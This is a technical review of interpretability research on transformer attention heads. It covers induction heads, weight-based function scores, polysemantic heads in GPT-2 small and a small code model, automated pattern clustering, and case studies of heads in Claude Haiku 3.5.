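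Because the method needs no text, its results don't depend on which passages a researcher samples or what replaces the head's output. It covers rare words as easily as common ones, as did the vocabulary-wide tests of head 10.7. It can also reveal a head's second function if someone has written a list for it. One of the 20 relations links a word to its first letter, which is close to what an acronym requires. In Pythia 12B, 13 heads implement this relation.

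Elhelo and Geva looked for head functions that nobody had listed. For each head, they took the 30 tokens that its OV circuit amplifies most, collected the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. For example, head 16.11 in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". This resembles succession, but a test that uses the names of days or months would miss it because the mapping is between units of time.

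Five graduate students checked a sample of these descriptions and found that in 80% of cases GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. When it was wrong, it had usually described a pattern that wasn't there. The method also can't represent functions that don't reduce to pairs of tokens, such as those that depend on position, and it finds fewer functions in early layers.

The main limitation of scoring a head from its OV weights is that the score ignores the QK circuit. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small has a score of 0.88 for copying names, but how often it actually copies them depends on the context. Elhelo and Geva measured a rate of 0.23 when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, and 0.92 when the prompt first gave examples of names being repeated.

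A score computed from weights doesn't measure how often the model uses a function. A head that can complete acronyms would get the same score whether it did so on every page or never. The sample from the Pile gives relative frequencies for head 12.0, but only for functions common enough to appear in 65,000 tokens. A function that the head performs once in a million tokens would probably be missing from the sample, though a test of the weights could still find it.

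## Induction heads on random tokens and on real text

On ordinary text, induction heads fit their name better than any other heads that researchers have named after a narrow test. Researchers usually find them using strings of random tokens, but the same heads also help predict repeated words on web pages. Ordinary writing often repeats itself, so the test measures something the model has to do regularly.

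Given A B ... A, an induction head predicts B. In a novel about a Mr Dursley, for example, it makes "Dursley" more likely after another "Mr". It attends from the second A to the first B. This works only if the vector at B contains information about the token before it, which a previous-token head in an earlier layer writes there. The rule is the same whatever A and B are, so it also applies to sequences that never occurred in training.

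### The test on random tokens

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by two properties. The first is prefix matching, which means that the head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. To measure it, the researchers drew 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged the attention that the head gave to the matching positions. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a simpler version with 50 tokens that occur twice:

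score = (1/50) · Σ_i A(second copy of token i → token after the first copy of token i)

A is the head's attention weight, so a head that always puts half its attention in the right place scores 0.5. The second property is copying, which means the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The copying score runs from −1 to 1.

The tokens are random to rule out other explanations for where a head attends. In a novel, a head might attend from "Mr" to an earlier "Dursley" because a surname fits after "Mr". In a random sequence, no token fits better than another, so only the repetition can explain where the head attends.

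Small details of the test still affect the scores. The researchers put a start-of-text token before the repeated sequence because some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored unusually low without it. They do not explain why, but many heads put most of their attention on the first token when no other token attracts it, and a random token may be a poor substitute for the start-of-text token.

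A high score doesn't mean that a head only copies literally. The paper describes three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters, all of which count as induction heads by the random-token test:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying | On meaningful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Continues names, phrases and sentences that occurred before |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the word in another language that corresponds to the next word |
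| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to an earlier line built from the same kinds of words |

The researchers tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to lines with the same pattern, often skipping lines that shared a word but had a different pattern. This head also has the highest prefix-matching score of the three. Literal copying may therefore be a special case of finding something similar earlier in the text and continuing in the same way. Three chosen examples can't show how common such heads are, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

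### The score on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues compute the same kind of attention score on a standard dataset instead of random strings. Wherever a pair of tokens A B recurs, they record how much the head attends from the second A to the first B, then average the results.

The two scores can disagree. On ordinary text, a head can score too high because it attends to B for a reason unrelated to the repetition. Random tokens avoid this problem, but a head that responds only to certain kinds of repetition can score too low on them. For instance, duplicate-token head 0.10 in GPT-2 small responds to repeated names but did not stand out on random sequences.

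Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to match more loosely. The score Luger and colleagues used counts only exact repetitions of a token, so it misses loose matching. The bias toward literal copying therefore remains even when the input is real text, because the researcher still decides in advance what counts as a match.

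Neither score measures what the head does to the predictions. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalized a model for prefix matching during training. The score fell, but the model still learned to continue repeated random sequences by reading the information from positions one step away from those the score counts. A low prefix-matching score is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't copy.

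### How often text repeats itself

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) gives counts of repeated token pairs in two training datasets, a subset of the Pile and the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu. A token counts if it completes a pair that already occurred in the same passage of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Text and tokenizer | Tokens that complete a repeated pair | Tokens that complete a repeated pair that is rare overall |
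|---|---|---|
| Pile subset, GPT-2 tokenizer | 43.7% | 4.3% |
| Pile subset, Llama-2 tokenizer | 40.8% | 3.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu, GPT-2 tokenizer | 19.9% | 2.4% |
| FineWeb-Edu, Llama-2 tokenizer | 22.7% | 1.7% |

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that a similar copying rule would have predicted 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. Aoyama and colleagues report that stretches of 1,024 tokens with no repeated pair are very rare, if they exist at all.

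The first column overstates how much the model needs induction. Many repeated pairs are phrases like "of the", which a model can predict from general knowledge of English. Splitting words into tokens also inflates the count, because each recurrence of a long name can add several repeated pairs. The last column includes only pairs that occur at most 1,250 times in 10 billion tokens. The model has had little chance to memorize these, so it must rely more on the earlier occurrence.

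These rarer pairs have a disproportionate effect on prediction quality. *Zoology* (2023) compared transformers with models that use gated convolutions, a replacement for attention that takes less compute. In its sample of the Pile, 6.4% of tokens completed a rare repeated pair, and difficulty with this kind of recall accounted for 82% of the gap in prediction quality between the two designs. The experiment compared whole models, so it doesn't measure how much any particular head contributes.

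By contrast, sentences that fit the indirect-object templates must be a tiny fraction of web text, so a head that matters on them probably formed for some other purpose. A head that matters on repeated random tokens may well have formed to continue repetitions.

Training experiments support this. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on web text and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. The best head's prefix-matching score at the end of training rose with that share. When the share was only 30%, no induction heads formed.

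The heads also need repetitions that are a good guide to what comes next. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish two quantities:

frequency = share of tokens that have occurred earlier in the passage

reliability = share of those tokens that are followed by the same token as before

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10. Of these, only the second A and the second E are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 2/4. The team generated artificial training text with many combinations of the two values. With a reliability of 10%, no induction heads formed at any frequency, even 90%. With a reliability of 30% or more, a frequency of 10% was enough. The models had only two layers, and the text imitated English only in which tokens tend to follow which.

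### Removing the heads on web text

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* tests whether induction heads found on synthetic text affect predictions on web text. Xu built 2,000 sequences that each contain a random pair A B, some filler, and then A again. In OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, four heads (5.10, 7.0, 9.8 and 12.14) gave B at least 50 times as much attention as it would get if attention were spread evenly over all positions. Xu replaced these heads' outputs with zeros and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

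On the synthetic sequences, the intact model's top prediction was right only 4.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to zero without the induction heads and to 1.3% without the random heads, so removing the induction heads lowered accuracy only 1.4 times as much. Xu attributes the small difference to other heads in those layers that also take part in induction.

The difference was much larger on OpenWebText. Removing the four heads changed the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much as removing random heads, and top-1 accuracy 7.5 times as much. Induction heads that Xu had identified on synthetic text in Pythia 410M also mattered on natural text.

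This is good evidence that the four heads contribute to copying in real text, though the exact ratios are uncertain. A ratio can be large even if the induction heads had little effect, as long as the random heads had almost none. Xu also drew the random heads only once for most comparisons. When Xu repeated the draw eight times for a larger set of heads in OLMoE, accuracy on synthetic sequences after removing the random heads ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%.

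Xu measured the effect on OpenWebText only at positions where the next token had already appeared in the text. This condition is looser than induction, because the preceding token does not have to be the same both times. It would include the end of "John gave a drink to", where the next word is "Mary", if "Mary" had appeared earlier. In GPT-2 small, induction heads help there by signaling where the repeated name, "John", first occurred. Some of the effect in OLMoE could likewise come from something other than continuing a repeated sequence.

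The restriction also excludes every position where the next token is new. An induction head can worsen predictions there, for example by raising the probability of "Dursley" after "Mr" when the text introduces a Mr Potter. It may also do something unrelated to induction at these positions. The test therefore doesn't measure the heads' average importance on web text, or the share of their effect that comes from induction.

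Some heads in the same study divide their attention. In Pythia 410M, head 11.14 attends most strongly to the first token of the text and less to the position that induction would predict. Removing this head alone still halved accuracy on the synthetic sequences. A researcher who sorted heads only by their strongest attention pattern would not have listed it as an induction head.

### How much has to match

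Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small both pass the random-token test, but Kissane and colleagues found that they respond to different amounts of repetition. Head 5.5 responds when a single token recurs, as in A B ... A. Head 5.1 responds mostly when at least two consecutive tokens recur, as in A B C ... A B, where C should come next. Kissane and colleagues call this long-prefix induction.

They first noticed the difference in features from sparse autoencoders, then tested it on random sequences with matching prefixes of different lengths. Both heads attended more to the predicted token as the prefix grew, but head 5.1 changed much more abruptly once two tokens matched. Its direct contribution to the correct logit also rose sharply, while head 5.5's stayed about the same.

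The difference held on text from the training distribution. When the heads attended to something other than the start of the text, head 5.1 was mostly continuing a long match and head 5.5 a match of one token. The team then altered natural examples of long matches so that only one token still matched. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 kept a score of about 0.45.

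The usual test doesn't reveal this difference because it repeats a whole sequence of 25 or 50 tokens. Nearly every token in the second copy comes after a long match, so both heads can score well. A test like Xu's, in which only one token recurs, would probably miss head 5.1. Requiring a long prefix makes sense on real text, where a single repeated word such as "the" does little to predict the next word.

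A match can also depend on something other than token identity. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. To see why, they split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The strongest pair linked a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

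As in literal induction, this head copies what it attends to, so attending to a line break raises the logit of a line break. The loose matching is entirely in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit copies. The team also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two different lists. "Induction head" describes all these heads well if it means continuing from a similar earlier point rather than repeating a sequence of tokens.

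Loose matching may require different heads from literal copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads from concept-level ones, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word. The concept-level heads carry out tasks such as translating single words, and the token-level heads are essential for copying nonsense. With the token-level heads removed, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Random tokens rarely form meaningful words, so the standard test favors token-level heads and may miss heads that do much of the copying in ordinary prose.

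### Learning from examples in the prompt

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also proposes that induction heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. The paper measures this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this difference. The researchers considered the evidence weaker for small models with MLPs and did no ablations on their large models.

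"In-context learning" more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads are also responsible for this. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. If the examples pair words with their opposites, such a head might write a vector meaning "give the opposite".

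To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average:

score = P(right answer, with the average inserted) − P(right answer, without it)

In seven of the 12 models studied, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores were related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

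This relationship can make induction heads look more important than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. But in models with more than a billion parameters, when they spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy fell about as much as it did with random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

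On natural text, the ranking was the reverse of that on prompts of worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens on 10,000 passages from the Pile. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In this case, the synthetic test with random tokens was a better indicator of which kind of head mattered more on natural text than a set of tasks made from real words.

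In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads, such as head 8.17 in Pythia 6.9B, first had high induction scores, which then declined. A label that is accurate early in training may therefore be wrong for the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

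Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. Induction may be a simple early version that helps the head learn the more complex function and is then abandoned. This doesn't account for the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout. Alternatively, the heads may be polysemantic and still perform induction, but score lower because their attention now serves several functions. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also hurts performance. That result shows that a function-vector head doesn't need to perform induction, but not whether the heads that changed still continue repeated sequences in ordinary text.

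## Heads with several jobs in two small models

A head can change its function from one token to the next. The clearest case is head 1.4 of a small attention-only model with four layers, trained on web text and Python code. In 2023, researchers tracing how the model completes Python comments found that this head has two different roles in that task. A later inspection of every head in GPT-2 small suggested that most of them also have more than one function.

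### The docstring task

A docstring is a comment that describes a function. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", in that order. In one common style, each line of the docstring starts with ":param" and the name of an argument. If the first two lines describe "load" and "size", the third should start with ":param files". The model predicts the correct name about 75% of the time.

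It could get there in several ways, for example by counting lines or by ruling out arguments that the docstring has already described. The researchers added more arguments to the definition so that these shortcuts would give the wrong answer. The model still chose the right name in 56% of prompts, against 17% by chance. It apparently relies on "files" coming right after "size" in the definition:

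1. In the definition, head 1.4 attends from the comma after "size" back to "size" and writes information about that word at the comma. Head 2.0 carries the information on to "files".
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 attends from the third ":param" to "size", the word that followed the previous ":param", and writes information about "size" at the third ":param".
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the match to attend from the third ":param" to "files" in the definition, and copy that word to the output.

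At the comma, head 1.4 works like a previous-token head, although it spreads its attention over the last few tokens. At ":param", it works like an induction head.

The researchers tested this on short prompts with three random words between two copies of the same token. A pure induction head would attend from the second copy to the first random word, and a pure previous-token head would attend to the last. When the repeated token was "param", or a line break followed by six spaces, head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. When it was an ordinary word such as "lemon", the head attended only to the start of the text, which the researchers took to mean it was inactive.

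However, the current token alone doesn't determine which job the head does. At a comma right after an equals sign, the head seemed to switch back to induction. The researchers guess that this helps with definitions that give an argument a default value, such as "size=None".

### Five million rows of attention

The researchers then studied the head's behavior on the model's training data. They drew 5,000 prompts at random and recorded about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern. Each row contains the weights the head gives to all earlier tokens from one position. If a simple behavior accounted for at least 95% of a row, they sorted the row under that behavior. Otherwise, they marked it as unknown.

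Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behavior, followed by inactivity and unknown behavior. In some rows, the head mixed previous-token attention with induction.

For line breaks followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of the rows were unknown. The researchers read examples and concluded that most of these rows probably follow another rule, in which the head attends from an indented line break to an earlier one with a bigger indentation. They also saw a few cases where the head attended from the word "width" to recent arithmetic symbols. The docstring task would not have revealed either behavior.

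This survey covers ordinary training text, so it is good evidence that the head's attention varies outside the docstring templates. But it records only where the head attends, not whether the model uses the head's output.

### Three behaviors, three templates

To test whether the behaviors affect predictions, the researchers returned to templates, writing one for each of three behaviors in imitation of code from the training data. They then replaced the head's attention pattern, one position at a time, with one that puts all attention on the start of the text.

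| Behavior | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% and 25% | 0.28 and 0.09 |
| Attention to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% and 4% | 0.55 and 0.11 |
| Attention to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% and 80% | 0.87 and 0.40 |

The figures come from ablating head 1.4 only at the position where it shows the behavior. Ablating it elsewhere in the same prompts had little effect. The head therefore contributes to all three predictions. A researcher who had used only one of the templates would have found a high importance score and given the head a name that depended on the template.

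The order of the three behaviors depends on the metric. Ablating the previous-token behavior lowered accuracy the least but lowered the probability of the correct token the most, by 0.47. The model had given the correct token such a high probability on these prompts that it usually remained the most likely token after the drop.

None of the figures measure how much each behavior matters on training text. The templates contain only cases where the behavior is useful and the answer is obvious, and the induction prompts use just three pairs of context and answer tokens. To compare the behaviors, one would have to ablate the head wherever each occurs in the training data and add up the changes in loss. The survey doesn't provide the frequencies needed for this, since most of the indentation cases are among its unknown rows.

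The researchers suspect the model uses one head for several purposes because this saves parameters. They did not find out how the head switches between purposes. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites head 1.4 as an example of why ablation alone can't identify a head's function.

### Crediting features to heads in GPT-2 small

Head 1.4 is a single head in an unusual model, but Kissane and colleagues looked at all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They used the same sparse autoencoders that they had used to find the features for copy suppression and long-prefix induction. Robert Krzyzanowski, one of the paper's two lead authors, inspected the heads.

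Each autoencoder covers one layer. It takes the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, laid side by side before the model mixes them, and rebuilds them as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction with 768 numbers, of which 64 belong to each head. The researchers credit a feature to a head according to the length of the head's slice:

credit of head k for feature i = ‖d_ik‖ / Σ_j ‖d_ij‖

Here d_ik is the slice of feature i that belongs to head k, and the sum runs over the 12 heads of the layer. With equal shares, each head would get about 0.08. Head 7.9 has a credit of 0.49 for its top feature, so that feature mainly describes the output of this head.

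For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest credit. He read the passages in which each feature was most active, checked which earlier tokens had activated it and which logits it raised, and judged whether the ten had a common theme. He mostly did not know which heads other researchers had already studied.

In 14 heads (9.7%), all ten features seemed related. For example, the features of head 8.1 all attend to an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and raise the logit of the same preposition. Eight more heads had only one or two exceptions, and four had features in exactly two groups. The remaining 118 were more mixed. The researchers count every head outside the 14 in their estimate that over 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different things.

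They regard this as a lower bound. Unrelated features are evidence that a head has several functions, but ten related features are only weak evidence that it has only one, because the eleventh might be unrelated.

The estimate could also be too high, depending on how broadly the reader groups features. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the surrounding text and raise the logits of words that fit it. Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but one could equally say that its single function is to track the topic. He grouped features more broadly for head 9.0, one of the 14, whose features concern what is happening to time, where attention should go, and things people do with their eyes.

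Some features may also have no clear meaning, and one such feature among the ten is enough to disqualify a head. The researchers sampled 30 features from each layer and could interpret 80% on average. If a head's top ten features were like a random sample, all ten would be interpretable in only about 11% of heads (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), and they would still have to be related for the head to qualify. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that some heads were disqualified because of flaws in the autoencoder and not because they had a second function.

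The credit formula is also an imperfect proxy. It uses only the autoencoder's weights, so, like the successor score, it doesn't account for how often a function comes up in text. It also gives low credit to every head that shares a feature with many others. An alternative is to measure how much of a feature's activity comes from each head on actual text, but this takes more computation. For the heads on which the researchers compared them, the two measures mostly agreed, but they gave different top features for head 8.5.

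### Repeated digits and web links

The inspection doesn't measure how much any of these functions matters to the model's loss. Kissane and colleagues tested this for one head, 10.2, whose top features suggested two unrelated functions. One is copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8". The other is predicting the random-looking string at the end of a web link.

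They wrote a synthetic dataset for each function. In the first, a noun and a digit are followed by filler text and then the noun again, and the model has to repeat the digit. In the second, the model has to continue shortened links to Twitter posts. They zero-ablated each head in layer 10 in turn and measured the change in loss. On both datasets, removing head 10.2 raised the loss the most.

This confirms the two functions without relying on the autoencoder. But like the tests of head 1.4, it uses prompts written to bring out the functions, and it compares head 10.2 only with the 11 other heads in its layer.

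For other heads, the team tried something closer to natural text, writing rules to select passages from OpenWebText in which a head should show its supposed function. The results were messier, often because the description of the head was too broad. For instance, a head they had described as continuing any ordered series continued only whole numbers, so the rule selected many passages where the head did nothing. Synthetic data helped them find the narrower description.

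### Labels from the templates beside the features

Wang and colleagues had already labeled many of the inspected heads by path patching on templated sentences from the indirect-object task, so the inspection allows a comparison between templated and natural text.

| Head | Label from the indirect-object task | Theme of the top ten features | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | Repeated tokens (eight of ten features) | Yes |
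| 4.11 | Previous-token | Previous token (all ten) | Yes |
| 6.9 | Induction | Induction (all ten) | Yes |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names, with some induction | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Completions with a capital letter, some tracking of context | Unclear |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles | Unclear |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Phrases of reasoning and justification, such as "just because" (eight of ten) | No |
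| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Specific concepts, such as time or actions involving the eyes | No |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties, such as "up", "full" or "hard" | No |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | Repeated digits and web links | No |

The two unclear cases could have something to do with names, since names start with capital letters and often follow titles.

Head 0.1, which is not in the table, is another mismatch. Wang and colleagues labeled it a duplicate-token head, but its top six features all respond to the word "of". The inspection identified head 0.5, which is not among the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, as a duplicate-token head.

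Kissane and colleagues remark that some heads from the task lacked the expected features, plausibly because their roles in the task are not their primary ones. The table fits this explanation. Attending to the previous token, finding repeated tokens and continuing repeated sequences are useful in almost any text, and the three heads with those labels all have features that match. Most of the heads with labels specific to choosing between two names, which is useful only occasionally, have features about something else.

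It would also help explain why GPT-2 small seems to have so many spare name movers. Wang and colleagues doubted that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and noted that researchers are more likely to find redundancy when they examine only a small part of what a model was trained on. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 may look like copies of a name mover on two-name sentences because those sentences use only the function these heads share with it.

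But flaws in the autoencoders could produce much the same table. When Kissane and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's performance on the indirect-object task was preserved for layers 1 to 6, but its answers changed noticeably for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11. Every mismatched head is in layer 0 or layers 7 to 11, while heads 3.0, 4.11 and 6.9 are in the layers that were reconstructed well. They suggest that the late layers may need a separate feature for each name, such as "the name Mary is next", and that most of these features are too rare for the autoencoder to learn. If so, a head could often copy names without name copying appearing among its top ten features.

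Head 9.9 counts against this explanation, because it is in a late layer and its features are mostly about names. When the researchers read a sample of 30 features, a surprisingly large number predicted a name from the context, and these relied most on name movers 9.9 and 9.6. The autoencoders can therefore detect name copying in at least some heads. Based on the inspection, heads such as 10.1 probably do other things on ordinary text, but this doesn't establish that copying names is a minor part of their work. Testing that would require ablating everything except name copying on web text, as McDougall and colleagues did with copy suppression in head 10.7.

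The S-inhibition label is too narrow for sentences that repeat both names, and it doesn't fully fit the original kind of sentence either. Kissane and colleagues traced how S-inhibition head 8.6 affects name mover 9.9, using features from layer 5. When a sentence begins with "Mary and John" and John is the repeated name, the signal from 8.6 makes 9.9 attend less to John, which fits the label. But if the same names appear as "John and Mary", the signal makes 9.9 attend more to Mary, the right answer. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in these attention scores over 100 prompts.

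### Clustering attention patterns automatically

Reading ten features for each of 144 heads is feasible, but large models have thousands of heads. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find the categories. They treated each attention pattern as an image of 256 by 256 tokens and trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of it. They could then compare patterns using the vision model's internal summary of each image.

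The text came from existing Java programs, not templates. The team searched the code for ten kinds of places where a model could complete it, such as a variable name, a number, a closing bracket or the end of a line, and added an eleventh condition of random tokens. Using 10,000 inputs per condition, they collected about 110,000 patterns for each head in three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The largest model produced 211 million patterns. They grouped each head's patterns separately.

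In the smallest model, most heads had only a few clusters. Many heads in the middle model had a wide variety of clusters, especially in later layers. The largest model had fewer such heads than the middle model, although some were still very diverse. In the examples the team looked at, random tokens produced few recognizable patterns and did not produce the square pattern that recurred on real code. A test on random tokens could therefore miss much of what these heads do.

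However, the number of clusters is a poor measure of how many functions a head has. The vision model compares whole images, so it puts the same square pattern into different clusters when the squares differ in size. The method can also undercount functions. Head 1.4 changes its behavior several times within one piece of code, but each piece of code is assigned to a single cluster, so these changes could be recorded as one pattern. Katzy and colleagues say that their method finds patterns but does not explain them, and recommend it for choosing which heads to study in detail.

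They tested whether the patterns relate to the model's performance. A classifier that used each head's cluster was 55% to 70% accurate, depending on the task, at predicting whether the model's completion was right. The informative heads differed between tasks. Zeroing a few of the heads most informative about line endings in the largest model raised the number of correct predictions by up to 271 in 2,000 runs, but zeroing too many made every prediction wrong.

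Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe each head by a short program instead. They showed a language model examples of a head's attention on simple children's stories and asked it to write Python code that produces the same pattern from the text alone. To score a program, they compared its weights Â with the head's real weights A:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

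The best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models are more specialized. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* takes the opposite view, that heads take on more functions as models grow. The clusters in the StarCoder2 models rise and then fall with size, so they support neither trend.

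A high overlap is weak evidence that a head has one function. For a substantial share of the heads in GPT-2 small, the best program attends mainly to the first token, as an inactive head would. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and the program gives it 100%, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%, even if the program misses everything the head does with the other 20%. Consistent with this, replacing heads in GPT-2 small with their programs affected scores on question-answering tests about as much as deleting them, until about half of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

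Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages from four novels. Oskin excluded such inactive attention and used fixed rules to sort the rest into 12 operations, such as previous-token attention and induction. Oskin then classified each head by the share of its attention that went to its most frequent operation. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median share was only 23%.

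As with heads 5.10 and 9.0 in GPT-2 small, the result depends on how broad the categories are. When Oskin merged the 12 operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure, all of them in the family that covers nearby tokens. The operations also mainly describe how far back a head attends, but a single function can span many distances. A head that always attended to the subject of the sentence would count as diffuse, because the subject may be two or twenty words back.

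## Three attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues examined three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 more closely than a survey of every head in a model allows. Their colleagues at Anthropic had already described two of the heads in studies of a single task. No task study had covered the third, and the researchers found the rule it follows only by writing their own sentences.

Their tool, HeadVis, displays the passages of a broad dataset in which a head attends most strongly. It also explains individual attention scores with a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The method treats the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, so the score between two positions becomes a sum over pairs of features:

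score = x_q · W_QK · x_k ≈ Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j · (f_i · W_QK · f_j)

Here x_q is the stream at the current position and x_k is the stream at an earlier one. The activity of feature f_i at the current position is a_i, and the activity of f_j at the earlier position is b_j. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The approximation leaves out a bias and whatever the features fail to capture. It also explains only the score, not the final attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the other positions too because the weights must add up to one.

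HeadVis once covered only Anthropic's own work, but in June 2026 *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced versions for 37 models with more than 36,000 heads.

### The line-width head

Source code, emails, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of limited length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts the line breaks in such text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word still fits. Its input is a list of tokens, without any of these quantities. For their dataset, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high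 probability.

Many heads together track how full the current line is. Several in the first two layers estimate how far into the line the current token is. A partly separate set measures the distance between consecutive line breaks, which gives the line width. Later heads compare the token's position with this width and attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the counting heads on other text, where some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to code. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and the few that disrupted it badly were mostly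 ones that occur in code. So a pattern seen on broad data correctly predicted a failure on the original task.

Luger and colleagues took one line-width head from an early layer and found three behaviors:

| Behavior | The head attends from | To |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | A line break | The previous line break |
| Split years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

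The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, and it also splits many long words. These three behaviors covered most of the passages the researchers looked at. The last two are arguably the same behavior, since in both the head connects pieces of something the tokenizer split.

To check whether the differences between tokens also exist inside the head, they used principal component analysis (PCA). This finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that one can plot vectors with many dimensions in two or three. The check works as follows:

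1. Collect the pairs of tokens for which the head's output is largest.
2. For each pair, record the head's query vector at the current token, its key vector at the attended token, and what it writes.
3. Run PCA separately on the queries, the keys and the outputs.
4. Color each point by a simple rule about the tokens. For example, a pair counts as a split year if a three-digit number comes right after "1".

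The rules don't use the PCA, so the colors would match the clusters only if the head's own vectors differed between behaviors. They matched in all three plots, so the head seems to represent split years and split words differently and to write different things for them. This is an argument against merging the two.

Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Two behaviors can differ along a direction of high variance that has no effect on attention, or along a direction that PCA drops. They are still "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic. They chose it because its behaviors separated cleanly, so it is a clear example but probably not a typical one. They did not ablate the head, so they can't say which of its three behaviors matters most to the model's predictions.

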